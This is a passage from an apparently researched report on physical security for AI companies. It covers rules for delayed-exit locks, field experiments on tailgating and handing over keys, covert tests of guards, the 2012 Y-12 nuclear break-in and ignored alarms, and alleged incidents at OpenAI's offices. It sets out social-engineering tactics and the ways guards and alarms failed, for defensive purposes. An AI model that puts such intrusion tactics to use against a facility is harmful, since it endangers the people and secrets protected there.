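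iDigHardware's *Decoded Delayed Egress Locks* (2026) compares the rules in the two American model codes. California, where Google and OpenAI have offices, is stricter on some points, according to OCFA and UCSF's *Fire Prevention Design Bulletin 0002*, guidance from the University of California, San Francisco.

| Rule for ordinary offices | International Building Code | NFPA 101 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
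| Longest delay | 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval | 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval | 15 seconds |
| Fire protection in the building | Sprinklers or automatic detectors | Sprinklers or automatic detectors | Both sprinklers and smoke detectors |
| Delayed doors on one exit route | One | No limit | One |
| Switch to release the lock from elsewhere | Required | Not required | Required |

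California allows a 30-second delay only in buildings for people with dementia, so an AI company there can't get the longer delay even on request. Cities can add their own limits. New York City's code, as American Legal Publishing reproduces it, bars delayed exits from assembly, educational, factory and high-hazard buildings, with an exception for museums. Officials may class an office's large meeting hall as an assembly space, in which case it couldn't have a delayed exit. For other special locks, the City of San José's *Security Doors Equipped with Special Delayed Egress Locks* (2020) requires an ordinary exit immediately beside the locked door, so the lock can do little more than discourage people.

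A fire or a power failure has to end the delay at once. NFPA 101, the more specific of the two codes, requires release when the sprinklers, a single heat detector or at most two smoke detectors activate. Neither code links the release to manual alarm boxes, and a reader of iDigHardware points out that such a link would let anyone skip the delay by pulling one. Good practice is to run the locks and the fire alarm from the same standby supply instead of giving the locks their own batteries. A company therefore has to expect its delayed exits to become ordinary exits in a long blackout, and has to send guards to watch them.

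The lock also has to withstand people pushing on the door during the delay. A test in BHMA's *A156.24*, the American hardware manufacturers' standard, applies 250 pounds of force to the door for at least ten seconds, until the delay ends. The door fails if it opens early or if it doesn't open on time under that load, as it would have to with a frightened crowd pressing against it.

Under the International Building Code, the release process is "irreversible", but iDigHardware reports that guards very commonly go to a delayed-exit door when its alarm sounds and reset it before the 15 seconds are up. One code official cited a building for this. iDigHardware sees no safety benefit in making staff wait. That seems right when the guard is at the door and can see why the person pushed it, but resetting the lock from a control room with a poor camera view would be harder to defend.

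Under the timing rule for guards, a delayed exit has an advantage over most doors because its alarm sounds before the delay begins. Guards can use the whole delay to respond, but it lasts only 15 seconds. If an operator takes five seconds to look at the camera and a guard then runs at four metres a second, the guard must start within 40 metres of the door to arrive before it opens. At a large data centre, most exits will be further away than that. There the delay mainly gives the cameras time to record a face and discourages people from using the door as a shortcut. It offers no protection against an employee who leaves by the main entrance with photographs of a screen on their phone.

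## Tailgating: field tests of staff and guards

Tailgating means following an authorised person through a controlled door without presenting a credential, whether or not that person agrees. A door that is accessible to disabled people stays open long enough for someone to tailgate, and a single-person vestibule is too slow for a busy lobby, so many offices rely on employees to turn strangers away and on guards to catch those who get past them. Researchers have tested both staff and guards, but rarely at badge-controlled office doors. Most of the evidence comes from similar situations, such as locked offices, student dormitories and bag checks.

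### Thirty laptops at a Dutch university

Trajce Dimkov, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen staff members, supposedly for a user survey. He asked them to chain the laptop to the desk, lock the office whenever they left and set a password. Then he sent students to steal the laptops. They succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts, according to the university's press release, *Stealing for science* (2012).

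Some staff had forgotten to lock their doors. In other cases the students told a cleaner or caretaker a convincing story to get the office opened, or posed as technicians. A researcher could lock the door and still lose the laptop, because someone else had a key. Training only researchers leaves out the cleaners and caretakers who can open their doors.

Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel (2010), in *Laptop theft*, combined tests of this kind with records of real thefts at two universities. They concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role in stopping theft and employees' awareness mattered most. Dimkov (2012), in *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies*, adds that the records covered two years. He counts "more than 30" tests rather than 60 attempts, perhaps because some tests included several attempts.

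Half of the attempts succeeded, but the tests had no comparison group, so they can't show how far better training or locks would have lowered that rate. The students also ran less risk than real thieves, since the security staff knew about the experiment and would not have had them jailed. Hundreds of outsiders walk through a university every day, so a camera there is of little use for spotting strangers. It may be more useful in an office where everyone is supposed to wear a badge.

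### Asking for the key

A later experiment at Twente did have a comparison group. Bullée, Montoya, Pieters and colleagues (2015), in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, sent 31 people with a script to the offices of 118 employees to ask for their keys. The researchers had warned a randomly chosen group of the employees about such tricks beforehand and advised them on how to respond. Of the employees who were warned, 37.0 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others.

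Those percentages correspond to 17 of 46 warned employees and 45 of 72 unwarned ones, so more than a third of warned staff still gave a stranger their key. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 43 percentage points. The warning probably helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

In Bullée's doctoral thesis, which covers 162 employees, 58.62 per cent of unwarned staff and 36.96 per cent of warned staff complied, according to the University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017). These results don't look like an independent confirmation, because the numbers fit the same 46 warned employees with 44 more unwarned ones added. In the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), Bullée says staff often handed over a whole set of keys, including their home and car keys.

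Almost nobody expects to behave like this. In *Psychological manipulation*, an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Bullée reports that only 3 per cent of academic researchers surveyed in the Netherlands said they would give a stranger their office key. A company will therefore learn very little by asking its staff whether they would let a stranger in.

The experiment tested whether employees would give up a key, so its results don't show whether tailgating would succeed more or less often. Employees should be more careful about a key because they have to agree to a strange request, while someone following them through a door may ask for nothing. But the visitor in the experiment also had time to explain a problem and offer a solution, which could have made employees more likely to agree.

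### A robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the card-controlled entrances of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator controlled the robot and had it ask passers-by to let it in. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be delivering food for an invented company. The robot was too slow to get in before the door closed, so somebody had to hold the door or press the wheelchair button.

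| Request | Individuals who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter with a food delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Signs at every secure door told residents not to let others in, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who followed people into buildings. Only 19 per cent of people on their own let the plain robot in, but 76 per cent did when it appeared to be making a delivery. Groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did. The group result is more worrying for a company, because an office entrance is busiest when people arrive together.

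Suspicion did not reliably lead to refusal either. Eight individuals and seven groups mentioned that the robot could be a bomb, and 13 of these 15 helped it anyway. *Automaton we trust*, from Harvard's engineering school, reports that only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter.

A talking robot is a novelty, though, and many students may have helped out of amusement. The groups were small, the trials took place in the evening, and residents began telling one another about the study. A human stranger might meet more suspicion than the robot did, or might meet less because people are used to holding doors for each other.

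Booth and colleagues knew of no research on how often people succeed in tailgating. They cite one test by the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. This result is the closest of these to an office tailgating test and by far the worst, but it dates from 1999, before the September 2001 attacks transformed airport security.

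### Guards who search bags

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sent investigators into 14 federal buildings with a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife. Guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025).

The Federal Protective Service, which oversees about 13,000 contract guards at these buildings, runs its own covert tests. GAO analysed 488 of them from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and found that guards missed the prohibited item in about half. In an earlier set, which GAO reported in 2010, guards identified prohibited items in only 18 of 53 tests. Guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items in the four years to 2023, but the detection rate can't be calculated from that total because nobody knows how many items they missed.

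GAO did not choose the 14 buildings to represent all federal buildings, so its result applies only to them. The agency ran many more tests, which make it unlikely that GAO's result was due to chance. But the agency's records had problems, and GAO excluded 41 of the 529 cases, some because the written account didn't support the recorded outcome.

The agency had attributed more than 80 per cent of the cases to "human factor". In several of these, the written account pointed to a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment, a badly done second search, or a guard who found the item and failed to notify anyone. These causes need different remedies, since retraining guards doesn't repair a faulty X-ray machine.

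These tests measured how well guards search bags, not whether they notice tailgaters. They are most relevant to the searches some data centres use to stop people bringing in recording devices or carrying out disks. A storage drive is smaller than a police baton and looks less out of place in an engineer's bag, so guards could well miss drives more often.

### Why people hold doors

Ordinary courtesy explains much of why employees let tailgaters in. The psychologists Santamaria and Rosenbaum recorded how 148 people behaved at a busy entrance and found that they held the door more often the closer the next person was, according to *A question of etiquette*. Tailgaters follow closely, so employees who stop them have to break a habit that is good manners at other doors in the building.

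Refusing to hold the door feels even ruder when the other person's hands are full. Elon University's *Protect your building access*, a guide for staff and students, describes an employee who badges in and holds the door for a colleague carrying boxes of doughnuts. The company may have just fired him, and even if it hasn't, the log contains no record of his entry. The guide suggests that the employee hold the doughnuts while he scans his own card, so she can help without breaking the rule.

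People may also let tailgaters in because they fear confrontation. *What is Tailgating?*, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, warns that most people avoid challenging a stranger and that on a large campus they easily assume an unfamiliar person belongs there. The institute offers no measurements, but its warning is plausible for a company that hires quickly, where many of the strangers at the door are new colleagues.

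Rank has less support as an explanation than one might expect. In the key experiment, half the visitors used authority to persuade the employee, and Bullée and colleagues found no significant effect. However, a sample of 118 could have missed a modest effect, and a stranger who claims authority is different from a vice-president whom everyone recognises. Saving effort doesn't explain much either. Twente's electronic keys had to be updated at special terminals, and *Physical Location of Smart Key Activators* tested whether staff with a longer walk to a terminal were more willing to let a stranger take the key there. Staff near a terminal were about as likely to hand over the key as those farther away.

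Apart from courtesy, the rule is also weak because employees almost never see any harm from breaking it. To use invented numbers, if an employee holds the door for five people a day, or about 1,100 a year, and one follower in a million is an intruder, she would let one in about once in 900 years. Shutting the door in a colleague's face, however, is awkward immediately. A company with 2,000 such employees would still admit about two intruders a year.

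### Training fades, and signs are not enough

The key experiment is good evidence that a warning can work, but how long it works is less certain. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested this in a 2016 paper, *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by phoning 48 employees at Twente and trying to persuade them to install software from an untrustworthy website. Some had received a leaflet and a card holder with a printed reminder either one or two weeks earlier.

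| Warning | Employees who complied |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

Eleven people are too few to establish that the protection disappeared within a fortnight, although that is the literal reading of the results. The researchers' test gives a 2.2 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the two warned groups, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 6 per cent. The researchers also gave the warning to whole research departments, so one unusually careful department could have produced much of the difference.

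The researchers counted employees as warned only if they remembered the leaflet. This weakens the random assignment, because people who remember a leaflet may be more careful anyway. It also means that the six who complied after two weeks remembered the warning but didn't apply it when a friendly caller offered to fix their computer.

Some habits seem to last longer. In a field experiment at the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, measures to get staff to lock their screens still had an effect up to two months later. This habit may be easier to keep up because locking a screen doesn't involve refusing anyone.

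Across many experiments, mostly on digital deception, training has a moderate effect. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis that pools studies from 2015 to 2021, reports an effect of about half a standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 69 per cent of untrained people. Bullée and Junger (2020), in *Social engineering*, found that the effective programmes were relatively intensive and had a specific focus. For doors, that suggests having staff practise what to do when someone walks up behind them, rather than take a broad annual online course.

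Bullée recommends repeating the training regularly with new material, because hearing the same message again and again may do no good or even backfire. He also recommends training new staff when they start, because young employees with only a few years of service were the most vulnerable to phishing emails.

The evidence for posters is weaker. The Harvard doors had signs and the students had recently received an email, yet most groups still let the robot in. The signs may have helped, since the study had no comparison door without one, but they were not enough. A rule that staff must challenge anyone without a badge has the same problem as the signs, because it asks people to do what they find most unpleasant. It may work better if employees can report the stranger instead of confronting them, and if everyone, including the chief executive, has to scan a badge every time. None of these experiments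 tested such a rule separately.

Stationing a guard at the door spares employees the awkwardness of confronting tailgaters, but a guard's attention can still lapse. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022), a review of research, notes that vigilance takes a lot of mental effort and that people can't sustain it for long. A guard at a lobby turnstile may watch thousands of harmless entries for each attempted intrusion.

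Companies nevertheless use these measures most. In a survey by ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, the main ways to deter or detect unauthorised access were awareness training, monitored video, round-the-clock guard patrols, and sensors and alarms. Only 18 per cent of respondents were completely confident that they could get an accurate headcount of everyone in their building, and without one a site will have trouble noticing an unauthorised person inside.

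With barriers that admit one person at a time, such as a vestibule or a security revolving door, employees don't have to refuse anyone, because a second person can't fit through with them. A receptionist with a button for the side gate can still be talked into pressing it, much like the caretakers at Twente. The available figures on barriers are weaker support, because they are opinions from a survey by Boon Edam, which sells them. *Tailgating remains critical building security threat, say security professionals*, published by Building Design+Construction, reports that 77 per cent of respondents considered guards with barriers, or unstaffed barriers designed to prevent tailgating, effective, but only 18 per cent of the end users used either.

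### Cameras that count followers

A camera can detect tailgating without anyone having to confront the follower. The system works roughly as follows.

1. The reader reports how many valid credentials it has received.
2. Software counts the people who cross the threshold while the door is open, and the direction they walk in.
3. If more people enter than have presented credentials, the system raises an alarm and saves the video.

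*Unified Physical Threat Monitoring System Aided by Virtual Building Simulation* (2022) demonstrated the idea in a computer model of a hospital. A simulated doctor opened a controlled door to an operating room, a second figure followed, and the system combined the door signal with two camera views to raise an alarm. Simulation lets developers replay the same scene as often as they like while building such software, but it can't show how many followers the system would miss at a real door, for example when people in winter coats walk three abreast.

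Alcatraz, an American company, markets its face readers as a remedy for tailgating. In the company's own survey, which also serves as advertising, 37 per cent of respondents said that someone had followed them through a secured door without a credential, and 58 per cent had never heard "tailgating" used in a security context. The survey did not measure how well the readers detect tailgaters.

NIST publishes tests of fingerprint software, but there seems to be no public equivalent for follower detection, so a buyer in 2026 has to ask each vendor for independent results or run a trial. The two error rates that matter are the share of followers the system misses and the share of ordinary entries that set off an alarm. Suppose a lobby has 2,000 entries a day and somebody follows on 20 of them. A system that detects 90 per cent of followers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other entries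 would produce 18 correct alarms and about 20 false ones every day. Colleagues who didn't bother to scan would cause nearly all of the 18 correct alarms. At a data hall with 40 entries a day, the same system would raise a false alarm about twice a week.

A tester would need about 300 staged attempts with no misses to support a claim that the system misses fewer than 1 per cent of followers. The attempts should include groups, trolleys, poor light and people walking out as others walk in. The false alarm rate is easier to measure because a few weeks of normal traffic provide plenty of entries.

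Like an optical turnstile, the system needs a guard nearby to stop the follower. Even without a guard, it may be worthwhile at an office entrance if a manager shows the employee the video the next day. Breaking the rule would then have a consequence that the employee notices, which it otherwise lacks. A company could test quite cheaply whether this changes behaviour for longer than a leaflet does.

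### From universities to an AI laboratory

None of these experiments took place at an AI company, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to one. AI researchers should be more careful than Dutch academics or Harvard students, because they know their employer has valuable secrets and they work in buildings closed to the public. But airport staff also worked behind controlled doors, and the agents got past them almost every time. At an AI company, too, it is probably true that a plausible story helps a stranger, that a recent warning reduces compliance without ending it, and that guards miss much of what they are looking for.

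An intruder can also try more than one employee. Suppose that each person admits the stranger with probability $p$, and that each one who refuses reports it with probability $r$, after which guards remove the stranger. If the stranger keeps trying, the chance of getting in eventually is

$$P = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-r)}$$

The key experiment's 37 per cent can serve as an illustrative value for $p$. If nobody reports, $P$ is 100 per cent, even if training halves $p$. If half of those who refuse also report, $P$ falls to 54 per cent, and if nine in ten do, to about 39 per cent. $P$ can't fall below 37 per cent, because the first person asked may say yes. Training should therefore cover reporting as much as refusing, and reporting has to be easy, for example by calling one number that a guard always answers.

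A company that wants to know how often tailgating succeeds at its own doors has to test them. Dimkov developed two methods for such tests that are designed to limit harm to employees and to the relations between them. This matters because people who feel tricked by their employer may be slower to report the next stranger. GAO's findings suggest recording, for each failure, whether the employee noticed the follower, knew the rule and tried to report it, and whether anyone answered.

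## Ignored alarms: the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site

An alarm on a door or a fence helps only if somebody checks it. In July 2012 three peace activists cut their way to the outer wall of the highly enriched uranium store at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Guards received the alarms that the activists set off, but nobody stopped the activists until they had painted the building. Y-12 had budgeted about $150 million for security that year.

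The main public account of the break-in is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the US Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General. The office investigates the DOE, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees Y-12.

### From the ridge to the wall

Oak Ridge Today (2012) names the activists as Michael Walli, Greg Boertje-Obed and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun. Officials described the activists' route at a September 2012 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The first fence, along a ridge at the edge of the site, had no sensors. Three more fences, with sensors among them, stood close to the uranium store. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, said guards should have arrived within one or two minutes of an intruder getting through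 the first of those three.

The exact timeline is classified. *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2013), the record of a later hearing, puts the break-in at around 4:20 a.m. on 28 July 2012. *Nuclear Facility's Security Breach Draws Attention, Concern* (Zalud, 2012) puts the sensor alarms at about 4:30. The guards then missed or misjudged several signals.

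1. They knew immediately that a number of alarms had gone off at the store, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.
2. An officer inside the store checked the area with a camera that could turn and zoom. Two of the activists were already through one fence and cutting the next. The camera showed them, but the officer didn't notice. Site rules allowed only fixed cameras for this job, partly because an intruder may be able to see where a moving camera is pointing and avoid it.
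3. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the window or gun port.
4. When the activists beat on the wall with a hammer, officers took them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up in the dark without warning.

The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the first guard to arrive stayed in his vehicle for a while, answering a supervisor's phone call. He told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He got out but didn't draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander about and take things from their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived, took control and told the guard to cover him while he put on protective gear, but the guard kept looking elsewhere. A lieutenant ordered a lockdown of the protected area only after this.

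The activists never entered the building, and Poneman said many more layers of security separated them from the uranium. In 2013 a jury convicted them of sabotage and damaging government property. An appeals court overturned the sabotage convictions two years later.

### Six months without a camera

A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", one step below "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, a similar nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no time limit. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said critical repairs should take five to ten days, but later admitted that this was a goal, not a requirement.

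Gregory Friedman, the inspector general, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that two cameras had been out. One took 24 hours to fix. The other needed only someone to flip a tripped switch, though Friedman doubted that the fault was so simple.

Routine tests missed some faults because staff checked only that each device was sending a signal. Another feature of one device had stopped working, and nobody knew when. The DOE Office of Inspector General doesn't name the feature but thinks it would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

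Slow repairs can create a backlog even when equipment fails at a modest rate. Suppose a site has 100 cameras, and each works for an average of a year before it fails. If each repair takes one day, usually none of the cameras is broken. If it takes ten days, about three are broken at any moment, and if it takes six months, about 33 are. At Y-12, repairs waited because the maintenance workers also had to install a new alarm system, and the site had not hired more of them.

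Y-12 made up for broken equipment with "compensatory measures", such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm went off near a broken camera. This is reasonable for a day or two. But federal officials at the site believed they couldn't press the contractor for repairs while a substitute was in place, and one said a substitute could become permanent because it was cheaper. Officers often discovered that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it to check an alarm.

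Several decisions about money and management made things worse:

- During construction, NNSA dropped an extra barrier that would have slowed intruders near the store. Officials disagreed about whether cost was the reason.
- The security contractor had cut patrols after NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller budget.
- One contractor ran the cameras and sensors, and another employed the guards.
- Supervisors sent the first two responders by mobile phone. A radio call would have reached the other guards and left a recording.

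Site managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults. Official ratings of the site's security remained high. In May 2012, a federal assessment found that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders. That finding was probably correct, but the assessment didn't test whether anyone would respond to an alarm.

### One real alarm in 1,001

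Friedman told Congress that squirrels and other animals caused a huge number of false alarms at Y-12 and that the guards had become "somewhat" numb to them. This is a predictable result of how rare intrusions are. Suppose that a sensor detects a share $d$ of intrusions and raises $n$ false alarms for every intrusion attempted. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d}{d+n}$$

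A perfect sensor has $d = 1$. If it gives 1,000 false alarms for each intrusion, one alarm in 1,001 is real, or about 0.1 per cent. With the same number of false alarms, a sensor that detects 90 per cent of intrusions does almost as well, at one in 1,112. Halving the perfect sensor's false alarms would improve the odds to about one in 501, a much larger gain than raising detection from 90 to 100 per cent.

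An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 1,000 times out of 1,001. In a laboratory experiment that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real, whether that was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. It is a guess that this pattern holds at 0.1 per cent, but if it does, operators would answer very few alarms.

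Ignoring the alarms is still the wrong choice when a real one matters this much. If an operator can check an alarm on camera in one minute, checking all 1,001 takes less than 17 hours. If a guard has to drive out to each one, at 15 minutes a trip, checking them all takes about 250 hours. A broken camera therefore makes each alarm much slower to check, and so more tempting to ignore.

The chance that a single alarm is false doesn't fully excuse the guards at Y-12. A squirrel may set off one sensor, but several alarms in a row, each closer to the building, are much stronger evidence of a person. Poneman said such a sequence should have triggered an immediate response.

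### When a second sensor makes things worse

Adding a sensor can lower the chance of catching an intruder. Suppose a sensor detects 90 per cent of intrusions and raises 1,000 false alarms a year. If the operator has time to check only 500 alarms properly, picked at random, a real intrusion has a 45 per cent chance of being detected and checked.

Now the site adds a second, independent sensor of the same kind, and either one can raise an alarm. Together they detect 99 per cent of intrusions, but the operator receives 2,000 false alarms and can check only a quarter of all alarms. The chance that the operator checks an alarm from a real intrusion falls to about 40 per cent, even though most intrusions now set off both sensors.

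The result is better if the system prioritises alarms where both sensors go off within, say, ten seconds of each other. Both would go off in 81 per cent of intrusions, and unrelated false alarms would coincide less than once a year. In practice a deer or a storm can set off both, so two sensors that react to different things, such as vibration and body heat, work better than two of the same type.

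Y-12 had a similar problem with its new alarm system, Argus, which became fully operational in May 2012. Argus was more sensitive than the old system but used the same sensors and wiring. False alarms and nuisance alarms, which have a real but harmless cause such as an animal, rose by nearly 25 per cent, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). The site maps on the operators' screens were cluttered with car parks and other irrelevant details. By October 2011 users had listed almost 200 problems with the system, 36 of them critical, but the project manager put them off until after the changeover.

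Schneider (2014) reports in *Security Upgrade Project Wrapped up at Y-12* that, according to an NNSA spokesman, Argus received all the alarms on the night of the break-in. The site's main contractor argued that the operator on duty was still getting used to the system and that nobody had updated the written instructions for responding to its alarms. The contractor was defending its contract at the time and so had an interest in blaming the equipment, but the auditors' later findings support at least part of its complaint.

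### Repairs, cameras and surprise tests

A repair deadline works only if it is binding and covers everything an operator needs to assess an alarm. Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in. It also makes sense to tell each shift which cameras are not working and to send a guard to any alarm that operators cannot check on camera.

Frequent false alarms don't always lead to neglect. Congressman Cory Gardner told the hearing that he had visited an air force missile base where tumbleweeds set off alarms several times a day. Staff knew where to look and checked each alarm on video. They may have been more careful because they were expecting him, but his account shows that a site can check frequent alarms when it has video of each one.

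Unannounced tests show whether staff behave this way when they don't expect to be checked. Guards at Y-12 had tested the perimeter every week, but Thomas D'Agostino, then head of NNSA, told Congress that a test means little if the contractor knows it is coming. A test was again known in advance during the inspection that followed the break-in. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test for guards in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him. The email circulating the questions had asked for comments but gave no specific instructions to protect them.

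Operators become careless when nearly every alarm is false, and surprise tests also raise the share of alarms that matter. If a site has 1,000 false alarms and one intrusion a year, and managers stage 50 secret tests, about one alarm in 21 is either an intrusion or a test. An operator who ignores alarms will soon miss a test, and managers will learn about the problem before a thief does.

### What changed, and what lasted

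Y-12 repaired the cameras, retrained its staff, added patrols and began building more barriers around the store. NNSA put the guards under the contractor that ran the rest of the site. Several executives lost their positions, although the watchdog group POGO complained in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that only the first guard to respond had lost his job. In September 2012 Poneman said that the site had greatly reduced false alarms.

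Three years after the break-in, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the problem remained. From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up on average more than 35 per cent of the alarms that operators handled each month. The average includes the weeks before the break-in, so it doesn't show how much the first measures helped. It also understates how rarely an alarm meant an intrusion, because the other alarms weren't intrusions either. They presumably came mostly from tests and authorised work.

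Operators told the auditors that the false alarms still distracted them. NNSA was replacing the worst sensors, but a review had estimated that a complete upgrade would cost about $300 million, on top of the more than $50 million already spent. NNSA said the true cost was unknown. Meanwhile, the site was using extra staff as another compensatory measure for the faults.

Glenn Podonsky, DOE's chief of health, safety and security, told Congress that inspectors had found serious problems at Y-12 in 2008. The site fixed them in 2009, but he believed the fixes had deteriorated over the next two years. A single inspection soon after the repairs would have missed this decline.

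### Alarms in offices and at AI companies

There seems to be no independent figure for how often staff in ordinary offices ignore an alarm from a forced or held-open door. The closest good figure is the rate of false burglar alarms in American homes and businesses. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a US Justice Department guide for police, estimates that 94 to 98 per cent of alarm calls to police are false. The rate is probably higher for an office door that hundreds of employees use every day, because each of them can set off its alarm by accident.

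Even nuclear sites may pay less attention to alarms in their ordinary buildings. In a later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that Hanford, a site in Washington state, tracked false alarms in the system that protects nuclear material but not in the separate system for its other buildings. An AI company could start by recording, for each door, how many alarms it raised, how many someone checked and what caused them. If one door causes half the alarms, replacing its closer or talking to the team that props it open may be enough, though alarms set off by animals are harder to prevent.

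The comparison with Y-12 has limits. Its guards were heavily armed, and some told investigators they might have shot the activists if they had seen them clearly. An office guard would normally call the police, so the response would be slower but a mistake would be less dangerous. The activists also wanted to be noticed, so they hammered on the wall and waited to surrender. A thief who wanted model weights would do neither, and guards who ignored the alarm might have no other sign of the break-in.

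Y-12 also had federal officials on site, outside inspectors and written rules on repairs, and its alarms still went unanswered. AI companies may do no worse, since their buildings are smaller and their managers may be able to order a repair without going through two contractors. In a rented data centre, though, the landlord may maintain the cameras while the tenant employs the guards, a split much like the one at Y-12. The inspector general published his findings within five weeks of the break-in. No federal inspector publishes such findings about AI companies, so outsiders can't tell how many of their alarms anyone checks.

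## OpenAI's San Francisco offices, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI has published much less about the security of its offices than Google has about its data centres. Most of what outsiders know comes from a newspaper report, a privacy policy and two criminal cases. In one case, prosecutors accuse a man of attacking the headquarters from the street, and in the other, they accuse an engineer of hiding a recorder in a meeting room that executives used. Neither case has led to a conviction.

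### Fingerprints, offline computers and closed projects

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security against spying. The measures included fingerprint readers at the offices, computers kept offline, and projects open only to employees the company had specifically admitted. OpenAI acknowledges the fingerprint readers in its privacy policy, which lists fingerprint and handprint scans among the data the company collects to control entry to its offices. The policy covers only personal data, so it can't confirm the other two measures, which rest on the newspaper's unnamed sources. It also doesn't show which doors have readers or how many employees use them.

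The measures depend on one another. Nobody can reach an offline computer over the internet, so a thief has to get to the machine in person or have someone else do it. The door to its room therefore matters more than it would for a networked computer. A fingerprint reader on that door keeps out people using a borrowed badge, except when it occasionally makes an error.

A closed project keeps its files from other employees who are allowed in the building. If only 50 people out of several thousand may open the files, everyone else has to get the secret from one of the 50. But those 50 still have to talk to each other, usually in a meeting room.

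### A chair against the front doors

In April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, allegedly struck the doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. He has pleaded not guilty. Infobae's *El juicio del año entre Musk y Altman revela amenazas, insultos* (2026) reports that a petrol bomb had earlier set fire to the outer gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The city's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, says that Moreno-Gama reached the headquarters, five kilometres away, less than an hour after the fire attack and threatened to burn it down.

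The reported allegations do not include anyone getting past the doors. Badge readers and people counters do little against someone who attacks the entrance openly and isn't after secrets. The timing rule for guards still applies, but here the guards are protecting people, so the doors have to hold until someone can stop the attacker or move staff out of his way.

The fire at Altman's house could have given the office early warning. If word had taken 20 minutes to reach the headquarters, the guards might still have had half an hour to lock the lobby, clear people from it and call the police. This works only if the people protecting an executive's home know whom to call at the office and remember to do it. A threat of arson also complicates a lockdown, since staff must still be able to leave by exits on the other side of the building.

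Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reports that members of Stop AI, a group that opposes the development of advanced AI, went on trial for allegedly blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. The group described its actions as non-violent and said it wanted to slow the company down. A stronger lock doesn't prevent people from sitting in front of a door, so the company has to bring its staff in another way. If it opens a side door for the day, that door needs the same reader and guard as the front.

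The lobby does seem to keep out ordinary visitors. The public defender's office tried several times to serve Altman with a subpoena for that trial at the headquarters, and its investigator eventually handed it to him on a theatre stage.

### A recorder behind a television

OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, as an engineer in July 2025, so he didn't have to defeat the entry controls at the front doors. On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced his arrest on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

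The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the criminal complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The same model sells for $24 on Amazon. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it on or around 28 September.

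Prosecutors say Alfozan prepared for this over several weeks. Between 17 August and 16 September, he allegedly used an AI tool at work to ask about meeting rooms, including where OpenAI's staff met outside partners and which meetings one room had that day, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli news report on the complaint. From 24 to 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building and hiding an audio recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

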